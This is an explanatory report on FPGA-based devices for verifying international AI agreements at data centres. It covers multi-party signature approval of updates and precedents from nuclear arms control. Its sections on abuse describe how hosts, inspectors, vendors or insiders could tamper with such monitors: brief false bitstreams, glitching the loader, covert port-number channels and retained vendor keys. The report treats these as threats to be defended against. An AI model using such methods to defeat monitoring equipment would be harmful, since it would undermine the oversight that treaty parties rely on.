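# Who may reconfigure a treaty verification FPGA, and how states jointly authorize updates

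## What is a treaty verification FPGA, and what happens when it is reconfigured?

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a computer chip whose circuit the user sets after manufacture by loading a file called the bitstream. Most chips leave the factory with one circuit permanently fixed in the silicon. An FPGA leaves it with a large grid of general-purpose parts that the bitstream connects, so loading a different bitstream gives the same chip a different circuit. Telecommunications companies, stock exchanges and armed forces all use FPGAs.

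Several groups of researchers propose using these chips to check international agreements on AI. The FPGA would sit in a verification device, a module that measures or records activity at an AI data centre. The host state, on whose territory the data centre stands, would have to accept the device. The inspecting side, which is the other parties or an inspectorate acting for them, would have to trust its reports. The bitstream determines what the device measures and what it sends out, so anyone who can load a new one can change both. Rival states would therefore have to agree on who holds that power and how to share it.

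### From lookup tables to bitstream

The basic part of an FPGA is the lookup table, a tiny memory that stores an output for every possible combination of inputs. The textbook *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018) starts with a table that has two inputs. These have four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), so the table needs four stored bits. If those bits are 0, 0, 0, 1, the table acts as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If they are changed to 0, 1, 1, 0, the same hardware becomes an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 only if the inputs differ. A table with n inputs has 2^n configuration bits and can compute any of 2^(2^n) functions, which is 16 for two inputs and about 18 billion billion for six. Most FPGAs use tables with four to six inputs, and the larger chips can have millions of these tables.

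The tables sit next to flip-flops, one-bit memories that hold a value from one clock cycle to the next. A mesh of wires, called the routing, connects them, and configuration bits open or close the electronic switches where the wires meet. The configuration memory therefore determines what every table computes and which table feeds which. The configuration file cannot change some blocks, such as multipliers and, on many modern FPGAs, one or more complete processors.

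An engineer describes the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL, which looks much like program code. Software translates the description into a netlist, a list of logic elements and the connections between them. A further step, place and route, assigns each element to a spot on a particular model of chip and finds wires to join them. The result is the bitstream, the file that the chip loads, which runs to over a billion bits for a large FPGA from the manufacturer Xilinx. Because a long chain of mostly proprietary software turns the readable description into the bitstream, a state that has studied only the description has not yet examined what the chip will load.

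Reconfiguring the chip overwrites its configuration bits but does not change its physical structure. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, a laboratory study of malicious circuits in FPGAs, point out that electron-microscope images of the chip do not help to find such a circuit, because the physical layout does not depend on the function programmed into it. If an inspector photographed the silicon before and after an update, the two images would therefore be identical.

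### Three kinds of configuration memory

Whether an FPGA keeps its configuration when the power goes off depends on the memory that holds those bits. Most FPGAs use SRAM, which loses its contents at once. Krachenfels and colleagues put the combined market share of the two dominant makers, Xilinx (now part of AMD) and Altera (then part of Intel), at more than 85 percent, and both concentrate on SRAM chips. Because an SRAM chip starts blank, its bitstream is stored in memory outside the FPGA. At each power-up, a fixed part of the FPGA reads the file in, decrypts it if necessary and fills the configuration cells. SRAM also allows partial reconfiguration, which changes one region of the chip while the rest keeps running.

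The blank start is awkward for a verification device because the host state controls the electricity supply and can make the chip reload its file at any time. Any check on who approved that file therefore has to run at every start, not just when the file is updated.

Flash FPGAs, mainly from Microchip and Lattice, store their configuration in cells spread across the chip, which hold their values without power. So no configuration file has to cross the circuit board at start-up, where someone could swap it. Krachenfels and colleagues warn that an adversary might still reprogram parts of a flash chip or replace the whole chip with one that carries a doctored design.

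Antifuse chips are the most restrictive. Programming one creates permanent connections inside it, so it can be configured only once. The parties would then have no updates to authorize, and they could correct a mistake only by replacing the chip.

### What the device would do at a data centre

In the proposals, verification devices mainly record network traffic and check claims about what the AI chips have computed. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, describes how recording would work. The host declares how it is using its computing power, including the code, data and models. Network taps on the cables copy traffic without disrupting it. For each message, the tap notes the time, hashes the contents, signs the result and sends it to a log. The host keeps the contents themselves. Later, the inspecting side checks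 the log against the declarations.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. In the common SHA-256 standard, it is 256 bits long whatever the size of the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an entirely different one. There is no practical way to recover the data from its hash or to find two pieces of data with the same hash. Handing over a hash therefore commits the host to the original data. If the inspecting side challenges an entry, the host must produce the original, because nothing else will match the hash.

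The inspecting side does not need to challenge every entry. If a fraction p of the records is false, m random challenges hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. Using this formula, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 challenges give a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreports one record in a thousand.

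Hashing protects the host's secrets only to the extent that outsiders cannot guess the contents. A chatbot may send its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If nothing else in the message varied, the inspecting side could hash every possible message in advance and look up what the chatbot wrote. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip computing 200 trillion hashes a second could uncover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together. The number of packets per hash is a setting in the recorder, so even an update that looks minor could expose what the host wants to hide.

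The equipment looks affordable, at least for the links that connect the facility to the outside world. Cankaya estimates that about 150 mid-range FPGAs, with their optical parts, could cover these links at a $9.3 billion data centre for $885,000, even with a hundred times the expected traffic. For the far heavier traffic among the AI chips inside, Cankaya favours random sampling, at roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the cost of the data centre, but finds the copper cables within racks hard to tap at all.

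The other job, checking claims about computation, comes from a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small "Guarantee Processor" attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. The processor could use data about the chip's workload to count, for instance, the operations that went into training a model. If it confirmed the developer's claim, it would issue a signed certificate without revealing the model.

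An FPGA is one option for that processor, and Petrie and Aarne's reasons for using one concern trust more than speed. Outsiders can publicly audit the configuration. The chip's regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to spot, and the parties can load differently arranged versions of the same logic, which would defeat many sabotaged circuits hidden in the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues, writing about network recorders, add that a saboteur in the factory cannot know what circuit the chip will later hold, apart from a few fixed features such as the position of its inputs and outputs. The tap must also keep up with the cable. By their figures, twelve hashing circuits that together handle about 410 gigabits a second would fill about 13 percent of an FPGA that costs around $4,000.

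These arguments come from design papers, and FPGA security research supports only part of them. Krachenfels and colleagues agree that FPGAs are less exposed than fixed chips to sabotage during production. But anyone who can load a new file after delivery could still insert a malicious circuit, and each side in a treaty would have its own reasons to try.

### Signatures and the four approvers

States could control loading through digital signatures. The signer has two matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers, and keeps the private key secret but publishes the public key. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file, but only someone with the private key can feasibly make a signature that passes.

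A valid signature on a bitstream shows that someone with a certain private key signed exactly this file. A state could still sign a harmful bitstream in good faith, because the signature does not show that the circuit does only what it is supposed to do. The device would also have its own private key to sign its records, so that the inspecting side can detect forgeries.

In an imaginary agreement, three states, A, B and C, set up an inspectorate, I. A is the host state, and one of its data centres has an SRAM-based FPGA that records traffic on the cables leaving the building. A, B, C and I are the approvers, each with its own signing key, and a new bitstream needs signatures from at least three of the four (k-of-n approval with k = 3 and n = 4). No approver can force or block a change alone, but any two can block one by refusing to sign. A has no veto, so B, C and I could together load a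 circuit that A opposes into a device on A's soil.

Suppose the recorder misreads a new kind of packet. Engineers correct the hardware description and build a new bitstream. Parties A, B and I examine it and sign it, but C does not. The device receives the file and the three signatures. Its loader, a small fixed part that holds the four public keys, checks each signature against the file and counts the valid ones. Three valid signatures are enough, so the loader installs the new circuit. If anyone had altered even one bit of the file after the signing, its hash would have changed and all three signatures would have failed.

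A full reload erases the old circuit before the new one starts running. During that gap, a recorder that reads a split-off copy of the light in the cable misses any traffic that passes, while a recorder placed in the line itself interrupts the traffic.

The numbers in this example are arbitrary, but the FlexHEG design uses the same principle. Petrie and Aarne require that an update take effect if and only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorized it. They add that different kinds of update could need different approvers, and that an update might change the rules for accepting later ones.

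### Where things stand in late 2026

No treaty verification FPGA is known to be in service, and the case for building one still rests on proposals and tests of separate parts. Cankaya and colleagues call their gateway, which would record traffic without any processor that both sides must trust, "conceptual for now". Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. For FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that uses power measurements.

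FPGA recorders are already in use outside treaty verification. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange has installed dozens of FPGA taps to record trading traffic, and a German FPGA network card has approval for NATO secret networks. This is good evidence that the chips can keep up with fast links and produce records reliable enough to use in a dispute. It is weaker evidence that they would work for a treaty, since an exchange that runs its own taps does not need a rival's consent to update them.

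Surveys of the field are cautious about whether the technology is ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists network taps among six layers of verification and warns that many of the technologies have "yet to be built or stress-tested". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. This finding mainly concerns functions close to or inside the AI chip, including FlexHEG, and a tap on an outside cable should be quicker to build. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, of which four provide for verification hardware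 outside the AI chip.

Diplomacy has moved a little in the same period. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI guardrails once in 2026 before their September meeting, but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Later in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, and talked about superintelligence without defining it. The US government also said that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision made with AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has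 explained how this would work. As of early December 2026, the two governments have no agreement to put verification devices in data centres.

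## What does a treaty gain from changeable logic, and how could each party abuse it?

A chip that nobody could change, such as an antifuse FPGA, would spare the parties any argument over updates. It would also tie them to the networks, AI chips and treaty terms of the year they built it.

### What updates would be for

An update could close a hidden channel that the designers had missed, such as one that the design by Cankaya and colleagues already blocks. The computer that opens an internet connection picks its port number more or less freely, so a sender can pass on one hidden bit by picking 5000 or 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, that comes to 125 bytes a second, or about 10 megabytes a day, and none of it appears in the message contents, which are all that the device hashes. When the data centre opens the connection, it can choose among some 28,000 port numbers, enough for nearly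 15 bits each time. The gateway in this design closes the channel by overwriting the port with a random number and keeping a table to translate the replies. If the designers had overlooked the port number in the first version, the parties could add this fix with a new bitstream instead of replacing every device.

The device's logic also has to change as network protocols change. In TCP, a common internet protocol, each side picks a starting number from which it counts its data, and a sender could hide information in that number too. The gateway has to replace the number, store the difference and correct the count in every later packet, in both directions. A new protocol that let senders choose the values of different fields would need different logic.

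New AI chips pose a similar problem for FlexHEG, whose processor must interpret how each type of chip calculates and moves data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in checking hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without it in frontier development. Manufacturers would take one to four years to change their designs, and the older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use. If every change required new hardware, treaty verification would fall well behind the chips it was meant to check.

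Treaty terms also change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a main attraction of FlexHEG is that the parties need not settle all their policy goals in advance. Suppose they cap a training run at 10^26 operations and later want a lower cap because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing. The cap is a number in a file, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system.

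Small changes can still do a lot of damage. In one example, a developer who reaches the cap must wait three months before bringing saved results back in as outside data, so reaching 10^27 operations through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. An update that cut the wait to one month would reduce that minimum to ten months without changing the cap.

The parties may also need to replace cryptographic algorithms that become insecure. Petrie and Aarne want signatures that resist quantum computers, which could break the common ones, and they think AI might bring such machines sooner. In an FPGA, the circuits that hash the traffic are ordinary logic, so a new bitstream could replace them. Since these circuits leave most of the chip free, an old and a new hash function of similar size could run side by side during the changeover. The algorithm the loader uses to check updates is harder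 to replace. If it sits in fixed silicon, no bitstream can change it, and anyone who learns to forge its signatures can load whatever they like. The parties would have to choose it very conservatively at the start.

A device that nobody can patch is also riskier now than it was a few years ago, because AI has sped up the search for security flaws and attackers can use it as easily as defenders can. Devices of the same type run the same logic, so one flaw may expose all of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to Petrie and Aarne's report, suggests that the first versions of the device's software might expire after a month so that the parties could patch bugs quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI advanced so fast that the rules needed constant revision.

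There is still a case for leaving something unchangeable. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimal fallback version that nobody could revoke, to protect against abusive updates. They concede that if it had a flaw, nobody could patch it without the users' cooperation.

### A factory that does not know the circuit

Changeable logic also makes sabotage during manufacture harder. The designer of a fixed chip has to send its complete layout to a foundry, the factory that produces it. As *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) points out, a dishonest foundry, a rogue engineer or someone who intercepts the file can insert or alter logic in ways that are hard to discover. The foundry that makes an FPGA sees only the empty grid, because the logic is loaded after manufacture.

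Trimberger made this argument in *Trusted Design in FPGAs* (2007) while working for Xilinx, which sells the chips. A saboteur has to guess where the sensitive part of the circuit will sit. The designer can make this harder by placing three copies of a critical part in different regions of the chip and taking the majority result, so that the saboteur has to corrupt two copies in the same way. If a hidden fault had a 1 percent chance of corrupting any one copy, independently of the others, it would corrupt two or more only about 0.03 percent of the time. The saboteur also cannot tell which chips will end up in sensitive equipment, so they would have to tamper with all of them and risk being noticed by some of the thousands of ordinary customers. Because all customers use the same blank chip, they can share the cost of cutting up samples to look for added logic.

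As an exception, Trimberger notes that the saboteur could attack the chip's built-in security functions. This exception is a large one for a treaty, because those functions may include the loader, which controls whose updates the chip accepts. Trimberger argues that the security functions take up a very small part of the chip, so verifying them fully is much easier than verifying a whole chip.

Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks*, think this is too optimistic. Testing can show that the security functions work, but a hidden circuit could copy a key without causing a malfunction. Clean samples do not prove that the untested chips are clean. Some blocks, such as the clock manager, are easy to recognise in the layout whatever circuit the user later loads. A saboteur could hide a counter there that waits a long time before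 it acts. Even the three copies depend on a voting circuit, which a saboteur could attack.

Later work mostly supports the critics. *Trojan-Resilient NTT* (2026), a paper on protecting a cryptographic circuit, lists compromised design software and a doctored configuration file as routes of attack, alongside the foundry. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to defending military FPGAs against state-level attacks, describes ten threats, five of which concern the customer's circuit design, the software that builds it or the configuration file. A foundry's ignorance protects against none of those five. To counter changes made to a chip family at the design stage, the guide recommends involving the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a US defence body, which would do little to reassure a rival of the United States.

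*Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) describes how hard it is for end users to establish whether the hardware they have bought is trustworthy. For chips in general, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers.

So the supply-chain argument is fairly strong for the circuit in the grid but weak for the loader, the keys and the other fixed blocks. A saboteur could also wait and tamper with an update instead.

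### What each party could do

Petrie and Aarne treat states under treaty verification as covert adversaries, which cheat only if they expect to get away with it. A state that meant to break the treaty openly would not need to fool the device. To a covert adversary, the traces an attack leaves matter as much as the access it requires. Petrie and Aarne think a state could put hundreds of specialists on such an attack. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, dozens of employees took part in the changes that let cars wrongly pass their tests.

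**The host state** would gain most from a recorder that misses some traffic. Cankaya and colleagues take a terabyte as the size of a large model, and a 100-gigabit link at full speed carries that much in 80 seconds. The host would therefore need to run a false bitstream for only a minute and a half before restoring the approved one, and an inspector who examined the chip the next day might find nothing wrong. Random challenges to the log would not help much, because they test only existing records and skipped traffic leaves none.

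The host has the building, the power supply and the memory that holds the bitstream, but it lacks the other approvers' signatures. It could try to hide a harmful change in an update they approve, or reload an older version that has valid signatures and a known flaw. It could also attack the loader, for instance by disturbing the supply voltage just as the loader checks the signatures. Evidence of cheating would probably have to come from outside the device, such as power readings that do not fit the declared work, or an employee who reports it.

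**The inspecting side** would gain from a device that sends out more than the parties agreed, which might include the host's models, its customers' conversations or signs of military work. It could reprogram the device to hash fewer packets at a time, which makes the contents easier to guess, or to hide data in the exact timing of the hashes. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might also use a device attached to the AI chips, as in FlexHEG, to introduce small, unpredictable errors that hold back a rival's AI development. The Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in a similar way.

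The inspecting side does not control the building, so its easiest way to tamper with the device is to hide something extra in a routine update, which the host then approves and installs. The host might never notice without safeguards such as those of Cankaya and colleagues, who give the host a copy of everything that goes to the inspecting side, so that it can recompute each hash, and let the host's own equipment reset the timing. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing sensitive data may take only one compromised device, while evading limits on how chips operate may require modifying thousands or millions.

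**The vendor** could keep a key that authorizes updates. On consumer devices the manufacturer's private key normally does this, and if a treaty device still accepted such a key, the vendor could bypass the approvers. The vendor might gain little, but its government could gain a great deal and might order it to sign an update. AMD and Altera, the two dominant makers, are both American, which other states would notice. The vendor would also need a way to get the update onto the device, such as a repair visit or an accomplice on site.

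Very few people would have to know about an update signed with a retained key. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that altering an existing chip design normally leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of sign-off. Signing a file might do neither, and the device would hold no evidence afterwards unless the loader records which key approved each bitstream.

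**A coalition of approvers** can abuse the update process without a break-in if it has enough votes. *International Security Applications* describes how a coalition with a controlling share of the votes could pass a rule that slows down a type of AI chip or model used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. Such a rule need not name its target, and according to the paper, there is no clear way to guarantee that rules will be neutral. Every member of the coalition has signed the update, which leaves the best possible evidence of who approved it, but that evidence only helps the victim complain. A coalition can do less harm with a device that only records than with one that can restrict the chips, though it could still make the recorder expose more of one state's traffic than of any other's.

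**An insider** with access to an approver's key could sign for that state without authority, whether for money, for a foreign service or out of conviction. Under the three-of-four rule, the insider would still need accomplices elsewhere. Someone who helps install the approvers' public keys in a new device is more dangerous, because they could replace all the approvers at once by swapping the list of keys.

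The loader cannot distinguish an insider's signature from an official one. The state may also struggle to prove its innocence later. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature is itself proof that someone signed, but proving that a key did not sign something would probably take evidence from every piece of hardware that holds the key.

**Any party that can withhold a needed signature** could also do harm by blocking updates. Suppose a state secretly finds a way to evade the device. When the others propose a repair, it withholds its signature and asks for more tests. It keeps its advantage and needs no access beyond its vote, and the only evidence is a refusal that looks like ordinary caution. If the devices lock when the current version expires, the state could also shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign any replacement.

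A host can also approve the repair and then delay installing it, for up to three months if permits run that long. *International Security Applications* describes another abuse, in which a few approvers sign the new version in public and secretly extend the old one for use in their own data centres.

The temptation to do this depends on how large a lead it would give. The same paper offers a simple model in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, while losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and that an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If p is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win, cheating is better than keeping the agreement only when 1.5 × 0.9 × p is greater than 1, so p must be above 0.74. Quick detection keeps p close to one half, because the others can respond at once. But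 p rises if only one state can use a loophole and that state can block its repair. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a blocked repair could unsettle an agreement more than the original flaw would.

### Why neither side can have sole control

The host fears that the device will reveal too much, while the inspecting side fears that it will reveal too little. Cankaya and colleagues address both fears by requiring that the host be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic and that the inspecting side be unable to extract the host's secrets through the device.

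A setting can favour one side even when nobody intends to cheat. If the recorder hashes each packet separately, the inspecting side can check a narrow slice of traffic with little recomputation, but short messages become easy to guess. A single hash for a whole month makes guessing infeasible, but checking it means recomputing a month of work. The parties have to agree on an amount of traffic per hash between these extremes, and whoever controls updates can change it later.

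If the host had sole control over updates, it could alter the reports that the inspecting side relies on. If the inspecting side had sole control, the host would have foreign equipment on its most sensitive cables whose functions could change overnight. Requiring a set number of signatures does not solve this by itself, since the three-of-four rule in the earlier example leaves host state A without a veto. To protect both sides, a rule would have to require a signature from each, but a known flaw could then remain unfixed for as long as they disagreed.

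## How have arms control inspectors handled changes to equipment that neither side fully trusts?

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same two opposing fears about equipment for decades, and they use two tests to address them. Authentication gives the inspecting side confidence that a device reports correctly and that nobody has tampered with it. Certification gives the host confidence that the device is safe to run in its facility and reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, sums up both tests in the requirement that the equipment must do what the parties agreed and nothing else.

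"Authentication" can also mean, more narrowly, showing that a record came from a certain device at a certain time and that nobody altered it afterwards. Tolk (2015) keeps this meaning separate in *Authentication in Arms Control*. A device with a doctored circuit could pass this narrower test, because it would sign its false records with the right key.

### Why a change reopens both tests

How much each side has to check equipment depends on who last had sole control of it. Brotz counts even an ordinary commercial product as host-provided if the host was the last party with sole control of it. So if inspectors deliver a recorder and then leave it alone with the host for an afternoon, they have to authenticate it again.

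Certification can give the host country an opportunity to tamper with inspection equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) gives the example of New START, a US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and kept it in its own storage between uses. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, argue for authenticating and certifying equipment at the same time.

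Brotz distinguishes two ways of checking a design. In an exact comparison, the inspector compares the file in the device with a trusted copy, or compares their hashes. The check fails if even one bit differs, so any change to the logic will fail. In a functional comparison, the inspector works out what a design does and compares that with what it should do. For an FPGA, this means checking the hardware description against the agreed requirements, the netlist against the description, and the bitstream against the netlist. Once a bitstream has passed, it becomes the trusted copy for later exact comparisons.

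When the parties fix a bug in an approved bitstream, the new version differs from the old one on purpose, so an exact comparison cannot distinguish a repair from sabotage. Both sides have to go back to functional comparison, which Brotz says is likely to leave some doubt even when the result is a match. Some of the tools it needs are still being researched or do not exist. Brotz suggests measuring how often a tool passes faithful designs and how often it catches deliberate changes, with one organisation planting the changes and another looking for them blind.

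The US and British nuclear weapons laboratories have studied this problem for FPGAs. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) extends the inspecting side's checks from the design to the loading of the bitstream, the operation of the device and its condition after shutdown. *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a joint report by the two laboratories, covers inspectors who must trust equipment from the host, but the laboratories expect its conclusions to also apply when the host must trust equipment from the inspectors. The US and Britain are close allies, so this work did not test whether rivals would accept the methods.

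### Records that no single party can forge

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on the narrower problem of how states could trust readings from seismic sensors that a nuclear test ban treaty might place on the host's territory. The inspecting side needs to know that the host has not altered the readings, and the host needs to know that the inspecting side cannot fake evidence of a test. Other states may have to judge a dispute between them.

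In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed linking two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. For example, a station might have two signing units, one from each side, and accept a reading only if it carries both signatures. The host could not change a reading without invalidating the inspecting side's signature, and the inspecting side could not invent a reading without the host's signature. An undetectable forgery would require all the parties to act together. None of the data has to be secret from any participant, and an outside arbiter can rely on it too.

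Simmons called this a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of development. It is complete only for the data, because the paper assumes that the parties already have a data acquisition system and considers only attempts to manipulate its output. If someone changed the sensor's logic to ignore small tremors, both units would sign the false readings.

The scheme requires every party's signature, unlike the three-of-four rule in the earlier example. That works well for readings, since machines sign them automatically. For updates, it would give each government a veto, because governments would decide whether to sign.

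### Equipment shared with nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sometimes shares measuring equipment with a state or a plant operator. Sharing saves money and reduces the staff's exposure to radiation, but the partner then wants to repair the equipment and read its data. The rules in Tolk and Zendel (2009), *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, strictly limit both. The IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and software patch. The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the partner may open it only when the IAEA is present, even though this can cause problems for the plant when the equipment breaks.

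The IAEA plans for an adversary with the resources of a state. In their slides, Tolk and Zendel assume that this adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can make a counterfeit to replace an enclosure it damages while breaking in. Partners often ask why the IAEA does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust partners want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, so the IAEA must treat them as potential adversaries unless its Director General orders otherwise.

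Before new equipment goes into use, an independent body working through a different country's support programme from the one developing the equipment checks it for weaknesses. In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (2017), Haddal, DeLand and colleagues point out that any change made after this review could introduce new risks, and recommend another review before the modified equipment goes into use. They also recommend checking the hash of all software on receipt and after installation, and getting the correct hash by a separate route from the software.

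Haddal and colleagues report that the IAEA often takes several years to authorize a new piece of equipment, and that it typically spends 90 days testing systems meant to run unattended before installing them. They warn that equipment designed today may lack the security it will need in five to ten years.

At J-MOX, a fuel plant at Rokkasho in Japan, the host helps approve shared safeguards equipment. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. The IAEA, the Japanese safeguards office and the plant operator each own and maintain some of the equipment. A joint technical committee with members from all three must approve the requirements, designs, test plans, test results and maintenance plans for shared hardware and software before work moves to the next stage. The committee normally meets twice a year,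 and since 2023 the parties have also held video meetings every two weeks.

One of the operator's systems at J-MOX will measure nuclear material left in the sealed boxes where workers handle it. The IAEA has to work out how to split the system's signal securely and authenticate the data so that it can draw its own conclusions. A network tap at an AI data centre would have to split and authenticate traffic on the host's cables in a similar way.

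The project also shows that equipment can age before anyone uses it. Builders stopped work after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and resumed construction of the main building only in 2022. Chew and colleagues warn that further delay could leave the plant with outdated software when it opens, and that the parties would need extra money for upgrades and replacements.

The IAEA's approach avoids deadlock over patches because one organisation decides on them. In the earlier example, the inspectorate, I, would hold the only key needed to authorise an update. States A, B and C might accept that for equipment that measures plutonium in a civilian plant. They would be much less willing to accept it for a recorder on the cables of their most advanced AI data centres, especially if they suspected that a rival had influence over the inspectorate.

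### Signed data from test-ban stations

The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest thing to a large treaty network with shared keys. The treaty provides for 337 stations around the world, which detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material. In 1996, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures, which every member state can check, for a multilateral system of this kind.

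Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network authenticates its data. A security token at the station generates a key pair. The public key goes to a certificate authority, which issues a signed certificate stating which station the key belongs to. The station signs each frame of data, and data centres in Vienna and the member states check the signatures. The Vienna centre does not use data that fail this check to detect events. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports any intrusion. Analysts can also compare a station's readings with the rest of the network's.

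The treaty body's secretariat in Vienna authorizes important commands to a station, such as those that start a calibration or manage its keys. These commands are signed, and the station must authenticate every remote command before acting on it. An FPGA's loader would check an update in a similar way, but a single organisation authorizes the station's commands.

States that did not trust each other would also have to agree on who issues the certificates. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how one international monitoring organisation handled this from 1999. The paper does not name the organisation, but its sensors for atmospheric compounds and for vibrations in the earth and oceans strongly suggest the test-ban network. Its members insisted that no single person should control any part of the system on which trust depended. The organisation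 considered threshold signatures, which require several holders of key shares to act together, but researchers had found ways to cheat in the versions then available. There was also no practical threshold version of the signature standard that several governments preferred. They preferred it because its keys were meant only for signing, so using it would not spread encryption technology around the world.

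The organisation therefore enforced k-of-n approval through office procedure, requiring several operators to request the same certificate before the certificate authority would issue it. Some sensors, deep underground or under the sea, could not produce a standard request, so observers at the site read out the sensor's public key, checked it and sent it on in signed messages. The organisation recorded what each person did. At least six contractors around the world had to work out the technical details between them.

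Under this arrangement, the finished certificate carries the certificate authority's signature, so a station or data centre that checks it cannot count the approvals itself. Anyone who took over the certificate authority could bypass the operators. An FPGA loader could avoid this dependence on a central office by holding all the approvers' public keys and counting their signatures, as in the earlier example.

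The host initiates physical changes to a station through another procedure. *Station Configuration Management* (Rembold, 2011) describes the process for 37 US stations, whose configuration Sandia has managed since 2003. A US board must approve a change before Sandia submits it to the secretariat in Vienna. Sandia then visits the station, tests the equipment, alters the station's operation and checks the resulting data. The secretariat makes its own visit and writes a formal report, to which the United States responds.

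After a major upgrade to a monitoring station, a board at the treaty body decides whether the station needs revalidation, which is for upgrades and equipment changes that have altered how the station responds. A separate group then reviews a standard report on the station's noise levels, calibration, status signals and data security, according to *Revalidation Process for International Monitoring System Waveform Technologies Stations* (Molero Alonso, Starovoyt and colleagues, 2023). Limiting revalidation to changes that affect the response is a sensible way to save effort with a seismometer. It would be risky with an FPGA recorder, because changing the number of packets per hash could expose the host's secrets without affecting how well the device records traffic.

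The keys must also be replaced from time to time. CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026), a tender issued in April 2026, invites bids to replace the treaty body's whole key infrastructure and move the existing certificates to the new one. Goods, services and any subcontractors must come from states that have signed the treaty. An AI agreement that lasted as long would also need to replace its keys, which would be harder because they would control what its devices do as well as authenticate data.

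Equipment is easier to certify for the test-ban system than for AI verification, because all the system's members can see its data and the host has little to hide from the device. An AI data centre, like a store of nuclear warheads, holds much information that the host wants to protect.

### Information barriers and the case for old processors

Inspectors can measure an object's radiation to verify that it is a real warhead, but the full measurement would reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is a system that processes the measurement internally and shows only a simple result, such as pass or fail, so inspectors must trust the result without seeing the data behind it.

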